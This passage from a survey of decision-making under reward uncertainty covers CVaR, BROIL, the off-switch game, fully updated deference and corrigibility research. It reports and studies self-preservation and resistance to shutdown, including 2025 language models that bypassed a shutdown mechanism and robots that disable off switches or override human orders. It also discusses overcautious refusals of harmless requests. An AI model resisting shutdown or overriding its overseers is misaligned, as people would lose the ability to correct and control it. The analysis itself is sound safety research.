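| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | Careful |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.25 | Balanced |
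| 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | Fast |

The agent picks Careful when q is below 0.4, Balanced when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and Fast when it is higher.

A designer can also apply CVaR to regret, averaging over the cases in which a policy falls furthest short of the best one. The agent then picks Balanced when q is below about 0.25 and Fast otherwise, and never picks Careful. What the designer measures can therefore matter as much as the level of caution.

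### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

In 2020, the standard methods for acting on uncertain rewards planned either for the average reward or for the worst one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combined the two in a method called BROIL. It was designed for agents that infer rewards from demonstrations, but works with any probability distribution over rewards. The agent maximises

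λ·E[ψ] + (1 − λ)·CVaR[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's performance under the unknown reward and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent maximises the average, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction q. (Brown and colleagues write α for 1 − q, so their α = 0.95 means the worst 5% of cases.) For the updating agent with q = 0.05, the choice is Careful when λ is below about 0.37, Balanced up to about 0.65, and Fast above that.

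The formula still includes the average because planning only for unlikely disasters can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because which cases are worst depends on the policy. Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

CVaR[ψ] = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / q)

σ is a cut-off, and only cases below it count as shortfalls. For Fast with q = 0.4, the best cut-off is 4.6, its value at w = 0.4. The average shortfall is 0.72, counting cases above the cut-off as zero. Dividing this by q gives 1.8, and subtracting that from the cut-off gives 2.8, which matches 1 + 4.5q.

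This turns the whole problem into a linear program. The agent draws N possible rewards from its distribution, with probabilities pᵢ, and chooses visitation frequencies, a cut-off σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each reward, so as to maximise

λ·Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)·(σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / q)

Each zᵢ must be at least σ − ψᵢ and at least zero, and the frequencies must describe a possible policy. Unlike the exact method for minimax regret, this method needs no yes-or-no variables. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

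The designer can set ψ to the policy's value or to the amount by which that value exceeds a baseline's, such as the demonstrator's, under the same reward. Brown and colleagues call the second option baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than with the best possible policy. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of each reward scale's zero point, but it makes the agent cautious about departing from the demonstration.

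They tested the method on two small problems, drawing 2,000 possible rewards for each. In the first, a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while waiting is usually cheap but can occasionally cause very costly damage. At λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, with q = 0.01, it sometimes replaced parts at the second and third of four ages and always did so at the fourth. Intermediate policies gave up a little average value for a large improvement in the worst cases.

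In the second problem, an agent has to reach an exit across white and red cells, and the penalty for crossing each colour is unknown. It has seen one demonstration, which crossed only white cells. An agent maximising the average took a shortcut through the red cells, while the baseline version at λ = 0 avoided red entirely. The version that used plain value still crossed one red cell at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and a detour crosses more of them.

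Both versions of BROIL did clearly better than an earlier worst-case method and an earlier method that ignored risk. The worst-case method put so much weight on matching the demonstration that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. However, Brown and colleagues compared the methods on the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimised, which favours BROIL. The comparison doesn't show how well BROIL's policies would serve a demonstrator whose priorities the samples misrepresent.

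Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that caution helped in some cases and was wasted in one. In one task, a robot learned from three pairs of ranked demonstrations that it should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. With λ = 0.8, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border. An agent that maximised the average over inferred rewards collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. Under the average reward, the robot earned almost as much for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, while the cautious agent also had to do well under rewards that gave nothing for being in the white area. But Javed and colleagues reported results for the best of several values of λ, which nobody can identify without knowing the true goal.

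Caution was wasted in a navigation task, where the more cautious setting, λ = 0, did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the worst cases. Training becomes unstable when it depends on only a few extreme rewards.

### Language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice, because they train on scores from reward models, which estimate how much people would like a response and are often wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten identically configured reward models trained on the same data scored the same response very differently. The paper's fine-tuning method penalises the language model more for departing from its original behaviour where the scores are less certain.

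The experiment compared 80 models trained with this penalty to 80 trained without it, for each of seven combinations of language model and scorer. In one combination, the penalty reduced the chance of ending up worse than the original model from 36% to 7%, but in another only from 48% to 41%. It did not significantly change the average score in any of them.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how several such methods are related. If r is the uncertain reward and c is a positive number, the cautious score is

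−c·log E[exp(−r/c)]

When c is very large, this is the average reward, and as c approaches zero, it becomes the lowest possible reward. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2c, so subtracting a multiple of the variance is another form of caution.

The variance penalty can be harsher than maximin when the uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve. If every w is equally likely, Fast averages 5.5 with a variance of 6.75. Subtracting the full variance gives −1.25, even though Fast is never worth less than 1. Much of that variance comes from firms that value speed and do very well under Fast, so the penalty lowers Fast's score partly because some results are better than average. Hahami and colleagues also explain why taking the lowest score from several reward models can do worse than averaging them. Taking the lowest discards every other score,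 which makes poor use of the models when there are few of them or they share the same errors.

Other recent work applies CVaR to the range of responses a model might give. *Risk-Averse Finetuning* methods originally needed a separate model for each q. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one small model that takes q as an input, much as a weight-conditioned policy takes w. Their results also show what happens when a designer sets the wrong level of caution. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, where higher is better.

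| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive film reviews, worst 20% | Positive film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained for the tested fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with q as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Too much caution lowered the film-review score by 0.12 and barely lowered the harmlessness score, while too little caution lowered scores far more in the worst cases. The film-review scores varied a lot between training runs, so those differences are less certain. The harmlessness score measures only harm, so a model would not score lower for giving safe but useless answers.

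Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to maximin but limit which rewards count as possible. They assume the true reward has correlation r with a known, imperfect reward in the situations an existing policy visits. A lower r allows more unfavourable rewards and makes the agent more cautious. To avoid excessive caution, a second version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with unknown non-negative weights.

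In simulations that included traffic control and pandemic response, both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that kept the agent close to the existing policy, and they were still competitive on the true reward. The version with known features performed worse when the true reward included a feature missing from its list, such as the political damage from pandemic restrictions. Limiting the possible rewards reduces the reward lost to caution only if the true reward is still among them.

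### Irreversible harm and harmful delay

Caution is most valuable when the agent will soon learn more and can't undo a mistake. Suppose every w is equally likely, and the firm will reveal its w after one week. Suppose also that starting with Fast does permanent damage, so the firm gets Fast's value for the whole year whatever the agent does later. Starting with Fast then loses 0.45 points on average. Starting with Careful and switching to the best policy after a week loses only 2.45/52, or about 0.05.

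An agent that maximises the average would choose Careful here without needing maximin or CVaR, as long as it takes the coming information into account. But the loss from waiting grows every week. After about nine and a half weeks, starting with Careful has lost as much as starting with Fast, so an agent that expects a longer wait should run Fast at once.

The argument for looking beyond the average is that gains to others don't make up for a large loss to one person. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A hospital might reasonably prefer a gentler treatment with slightly worse results for the majority. Passengers and regulators may similarly accept a slower self-driving car in return for knowing that it avoids disaster even in unusual situations.

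This argument is weaker when doing nothing also causes harm. An office robot that treats every unknown feature as locked can take a route it knows to be safe. The updating agent has no such option, because a firm may be attacked while a security fix is delayed. Similarly, a patient may get sicker while a doctor waits for certainty, and an assistant that refuses a harmless medical question may leave someone without useful advice.

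Caution can also favour action. In Brown and colleagues' factory example, the cautious policy replaced parts while the average-maximising policy did nothing, because the model included the possible damage from waiting. If the updating agent's reliability score counted outages but not break-ins through unpatched software, Careful would look safer than it is, and a more cautious rule would be more likely to choose it by mistake.

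### Setting the level of caution

A designer can start by calculating how much each level of protection reduces average value. For the updating agent, raising the lowest value from 1 to 2 reduces the average by 0.5 points, and raising it from 2 to 3 reduces the average by another 1.5. A manager can more easily judge whether either trade is worthwhile than choose a value for q or λ.

Without such a calculation, the setting is often arbitrary. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a system that manages patients' blood glucose. They acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to choose r. The earlier method they compared against used the value that did best on the true reward, which a real designer doesn't know.

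A designer should also keep the agent's level of caution separate from its beliefs. Exaggerating the probability of bad cases may produce a cautious choice today, but it also distorts what the agent learns from later answers and its decisions about when to defer to a human.

The people harmed by caution are often not the ones who choose it. If an agent serves 100 firms whose weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and switches them all from Fast to Careful, about 30 firms gain an average of 1.5 points each and the other 70 lose an average of 3.5. A provider still has a reason to switch them if firms blame it for outages but not for late updates. Firms notice an outage, but they may never find out what they would have gained from faster updates.

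Rigter suggests it might be even better to let each patient choose a treatment according to their own attitude to risk. Models that accept q as an input make a similar choice technically possible for software users. The provider would still have to limit that choice where the harm falls on someone else, for example when a firm's outage also cuts off its customers.

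## When to hand the decision to the human

An agent that is uncertain about the weights can defer, leaving the choice, or a veto over it, to the human. Suppose the firm's manager knows w and will pick the best of the three policies, but doing so takes attention worth c points to the firm. Whether the agent should defer depends on c and on its decision rule.

If every w is equally likely, a Bayesian agent gets an average of 5.5 by running Fast. If the manager chooses, the average is 5.952 − c, so the agent defers when c is below 0.452.

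An agent using minimax regret compares the worst case of each option. Choosing Balanced could lose the firm as much as 2 points. Deferring always gives the firm its best policy but loses c points, so the agent defers when c is below 2. If c is 1, it interrupts the manager, while the Bayesian agent doesn't.

A maximin agent that has to pick one policy chooses Careful, whose lowest value is 3. If the manager chooses, the lowest value is about 3.714 − c, at w = 2/7, where the best policy is worth about 3.714. The agent therefore defers to the manager when c is below about 0.714.

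| Rule | Without the manager | If the manager chooses | Defers when c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, every w equally likely | Average value 5.5 | Average value 5.952 − c | 0.452 |
| Minimax regret | Maximum regret 2 | Regret always c | 2 |
| Maximin, one policy | Lowest value 3 | Lowest value 3.714 − c | 0.714 |
| Maximin, randomising | Lowest value 3.714 | Lowest value 3.714 − c | Never defers |

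The last row may look like an accident of the numbers, but it holds in general. If p is a random mixture of policies and v(p) is its average value vector, the minimax theorem of game theory says that

max over p of [min over w of w·v(p)] = min over w of [max over p of w·v(p)]

The left side is the worst case for an agent that commits to a mixture before learning w, and the right side is the worst case for one that learns w first. The theorem applies because the weighted sum is linear in both p and w, and any average of two feasible weightings is also feasible. A question that reveals only part of w can't help more than learning all of it. A maximin agent that can randomise therefore never has a reason to give anything up to get an answer. A firm that cares only about speed would gain more than 6 points if the agent asked, but gains outside the worst case don't affect a maximin agent's choice.

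If the firm can easily undo the agent's choice, the manager can also step in after the agent acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent often judged this better than asking first.

### The off-switch game

Most research on deferring uses a simpler model, in which the human can only allow or block a single action. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used it to study when a robot has a reason to leave its own off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot wants the best result for the human and has three possible moves:

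- **Act:** It carries out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the off switch. The human gets U.
- **Propose:** It announces the action and waits. The human gets U by allowing the action, or 0 by switching the robot off.
- **Switch itself off:** The human gets 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to propose is

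Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Δ is the expected value of proposing the action to the human, minus the value of the better alternative. A rational human allows the action when its value to them, U, is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. With a rational human, the robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is that the action is good.

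The robot can't just replace its uncertainty about U with an average here, because it can learn from the human's decision whether U is positive. Waiting for that decision helps only if the robot treats it as evidence. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves.

The result also depends on the human's judgment. If the robot already knows U, proposing can only introduce mistakes, so proposing is optimal only if the human never makes any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

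### A human who makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of proposing for any belief about U and any rate of human error. If r₊ is the probability that the human allows a good action and r₋ the probability that they block a bad one, proposing is worth

P(U ≥ 0)·r₊·E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0)·(1 − r₋)·E[U | U < 0]

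Suppose the updating agent is considering a major release that is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Move | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Install without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Ask a manager who is always right | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Ask a manager who is wrong 20% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 | 6.8 |

With the third manager, the agent should install the release without asking. The break-even error rate is 2/11, or about 18%.

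The value of asking also depends on which errors the manager makes. If the manager approves everything out of habit, asking is worth 7, the same as not asking. If the manager never blocks a good release and catches half of the bad ones, asking is worth 8. But if the manager catches every bad release and also blocks a quarter of the good ones, asking is worth only 6.75. Good releases are so common in this example that blocking a quarter of them loses more than catching every bad one saves.

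Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve:

Δ = σ²·E[π̇] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

- μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and |μ| is its size without the sign. A large |μ| means that the robot strongly favours either acting or switching itself off.
- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, which measures its uncertainty about U.
- π̇ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. E[π̇] averages this slope over the robot's belief. It is zero for a human who decides at random.
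- Pr(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, either by blocking an action with a positive μ or by allowing one with a negative μ.

The first term is the benefit that comes from the human's corrections depending on U. The second is the expected loss from those corrections if they were unrelated to U. If μ is 1 and σ is 2, a rational human blocks the action 30.9% of the time. E[π̇] is then the height of the bell curve at zero, 0.176, and Δ is 4 × 0.176 − 0.309, or about 0.40. If the human blocked actions equally often but at random, Δ would be −0.31.

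For a positive μ, the formula follows from the bell curve identity E[π(U)·U] = μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π̇]. Subtracting μ, the value of acting at once, leaves σ²·E[π̇] minus μ times the probability of being switched off. If the human follows the logistic model, the slope π̇ is β·π(1 − π), where β again measures reliability.

### Too much uncertainty or too little

Since Δ grows with σ², a designer could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but the customer may be worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy reading of what a customer wanted. Making the robot treat the reading as noisier than it was strengthened the incentive to propose. However, the average value for the customer was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and fell as the designer added more uncertainty.

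The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Human oversight doesn't prevent this loss, because a veto can stop a bad proposal but can't reveal a better one. The updating agent would have a similar problem if its designer reset its beliefs after the firm had said it preferred Fast to Careful. The agent would again be willing to use up to 0.452 points of the manager's attention for a decision now worth only about 0.002.

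The opposite mistake is to ignore uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who makes mistakes. They then simulated robots that learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. In 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The three methods tested for calculating uncertainty gave similar results, so a rough estimate of it is good enough for this purpose.

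Benavoli and colleagues also show that if a robot is penalised for every message and has no uncertainty, it won't defer even to a perfectly rational human. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for messages. This would keep the manager involved, but messages take up the manager's time, and an agent that ignores this will interrupt too often. A firm that wants to supervise for its own reasons could instead require approval for certain decisions.

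### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with accurate beliefs will defer less as it learns. After the firm says it prefers Fast to Careful, the Bayesian updating agent's threshold for c falls from 0.452 to about 0.002, and the minimax-regret agent's falls from 2 to 0.1. Once either agent is sure that w is above 1/3, its threshold is zero.

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The article *updated deference* describes a case in which we tell an AI to let us shut it down because we know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. The AI might do even better by observing us until it has learned what we know, after which it would have no further reason to defer.

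*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group MIRI, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's group CHAI, which favours building AI that is uncertain about human preferences. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but learning the answer wouldn't stop it from making paperclips.

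Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

One reply is that an agent that has learned what people want should sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot an order at every step. The human knows the true weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers the weights from the orders so far and decides whether to follow the latest one.

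If a robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the weights is provably never worse, on average, than always obeying. Always obeying is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. An unreliable human eventually gains more from a robot that acts on its estimate, but the gain takes longer because unreliable orders carry less information.

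For example, if the updating agent has concluded that w is close to 0.8 and the manager clicks Careful by mistake, the agent keeps running Fast. This saves the firm 5 points if the agent is right about w. But if the manager clicks Careful because the firm's priorities have changed, the agent will still keep running Fast.

An agent of this kind treats an order to shut down as evidence about what the human wants and can weigh it against other evidence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Ryan Carey argues. Both sides can accept the theorems but disagree about how far a designer should rely on the agent's model being correct.

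### When the agent's model is wrong

In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features to describe what the human cared about, and others too many. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed.

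The updating agent would make the same error if it didn't know the firm wanted to avoid night work. Suppose the manager orders a policy worth (7,1) because it needs no night work. Balanced is better on both goals the agent knows about, so no w makes the ordered policy best. The agent concludes that the manager made a mistake and runs Balanced.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing features that matter to the person. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in their simulation, and checks how often it would have followed each order if that order were its only evidence about the weights. With the right features it nearly always would, so a low rate suggests that something is missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when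 they weren't.

The test relies on a robot that picks the weights that best explain the orders, without using a prior. This robot follows the human's first order whenever any robot that acts on estimated weights would. A wrong estimate of the human's reliability, β, also doesn't change its behaviour. In Milli and colleagues' model the weights don't have to sum to one, so a wrong β only multiplies them all by the same number. A robot that averages over its beliefs can change its behaviour when β is wrong.

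*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can stop a robot from deferring to a human at all. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. But in 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

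A robot with this error estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 points, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever θ is. Although the robot is still uncertain about θ, nothing it could learn would change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. The human loses 50 points when θ is 1 and the robot has this error, which happens 5% of the time. That lowers the average by 2.5 points, and since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

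Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown command works, it will, and the average is negative again.

Changing the robot's rewards doesn't reliably solve this either. If the robot gets a large bonus for shutting down, even a robot without the error shuts down instead of doing its job. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have expected to get, whether it stays within reach of the button depends on whether avoiding the button is slightly worse or slightly better for it.

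Carey's numbers are invented, so they don't show how common such errors are. The argument is still strong, because people want an off switch for when other safeguards have failed, and a switch that depends on the robot having the right rewards and prior can fail in exactly those cases. Carey also points out that fixing some kinds of modelling error leaves the robot incorrigible with respect to the others, and argues for designs that need only a small, verified part of the system to work correctly.

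### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another approach is to rank obeying a shutdown command above every other goal, instead of trading it off against them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which an agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero, or tamper with its reward so that it stays at more than twice its normal maximum. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction across all such problems. The paper instead gives the agent separate safety rewards that rank above the task reward.

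Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying a shutdown command earns 100 points and each remaining task earns 10, the agent will obey when it has nine tasks left but not when it has eleven. An infinite bonus would make all differences between tasks irrelevant. They propose that the agent compare its options on obedience first and consider the task's value only to break ties. No set of trade-off weights can express this rule, just as none can express a minimum level of reliability.

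In experiments, leading language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will follow a ranking just because its instructions contain one.

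Strict priorities are hard to apply to vaguer commands. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent with an absolute rule against killing could never drive. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is easier because the command is clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. The updating agent would need similar preparation, since stopping halfway through an installation could itself take the systems down.

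A ranking of this kind determines what the agent does when someone tells it to stop, but not when the agent should ask for a decision. The agent still has to weigh the benefit of asking against how much of the manager's attention it would take.

### Private information

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. In its main example, an AI has code that will delete some files for a human. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

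| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks for permission and can't tell the human which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average across both versions.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Their average payoff is then 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. The AI bypasses the human half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing. This helps partly because the human can infer from a request that the code is new.

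The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

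Communication solves the problem if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. In the main example, it only has to say whether the code is old or new. The human can then make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2. But partial communication can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

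If the human learns nothing from the fact that the AI has asked, giving them more information can lower the average payoff. An AI that wants to help might therefore have a reason to keep them less informed.

All these results assume a single decision, a rational human and no downside to asking. Even so, they suggest that if the updating agent knows the next release has a serious fault, it should tell the manager so when it asks for a choice between Fast and Careful.

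### Options the human cannot rank

People may also look less reliable than they are when an agent asks them to choose between options they can't rank. Suppose the manager has no fixed w and uses a slightly different weight for each comparison, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. At w = 0.4, Fast is worth 1 point more than Careful, but the manager still picks Careful about 18% of the time. Balanced is also worth 1 point more than a policy worth (7,1), but the manager always picks Balanced because it is better on both goals.

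Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a robot assumes a single fixed utility, a person with conflicting goals will seem to make random errors, which are larger where the goals conflict more. A robot with no uncertainty then won't defer to the person, even though the person is perfectly rational. They think this is a flaw in the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which people have to pick one of two responses.

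Their solution is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn a separate value for each goal. They prove that if the human is rational, no other move is then better than deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain, another move is always better than deferring. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the case.

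This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because one move counts as better than another only if it dominates across goals. Acting and deferring may be incomparable, in which case the result doesn't imply that the robot should defer. The model also assumes that the human keeps the current option unless the new one is clearly better. If "clearly better" means better on both goals, none of the three updating policies beats another, so the manager would keep whichever one the agent was already running. Incomplete preferences are therefore a good reason to involve the manager, but they don't provide a way to choose.

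### Correcting a robot in one move

When a person and a robot work side by side, the person may have to correct the robot through their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can make this impossible by interpreting actions too literally. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. The human wants either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one more at the side and one on top.

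A literal robot assumes that the human is only trying to place a correct block. If the human wants A, the next block must go at the side. If the human wants B, it could equally well go at the side or on top. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, seeing the human place a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is B and places its block at the side. So a human who wants A can't get it, whatever they do.

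Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes the human chooses actions to communicate their goal. Someone who wants B should place a block on top, because even a literal robot is less likely to misread that move. A block at the side therefore signals A. As the human's assumed reliability increases, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever its prior was.

This single round of reasoning provably gives the best possible strategy for the whole task if each goal has its own distinct signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the value of the result. The proof takes the limit in which both sides become perfectly reliable. The method also checks whether a task meets these conditions, and takes no longer than planning for a human whose goal the robot already knows.

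Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block example, without human participants. A person might not know that their actions will count as signals. Suppose the prior for A is 0.1, and people who want B place their block at the side half the time. A literal robot always builds B and is wrong 10% of the time. The new robot builds A whenever it sees a block at the side, so it is wrong 45% of the time. The robot's designers would have to teach people the convention first, since people who know it can get either shape every time.
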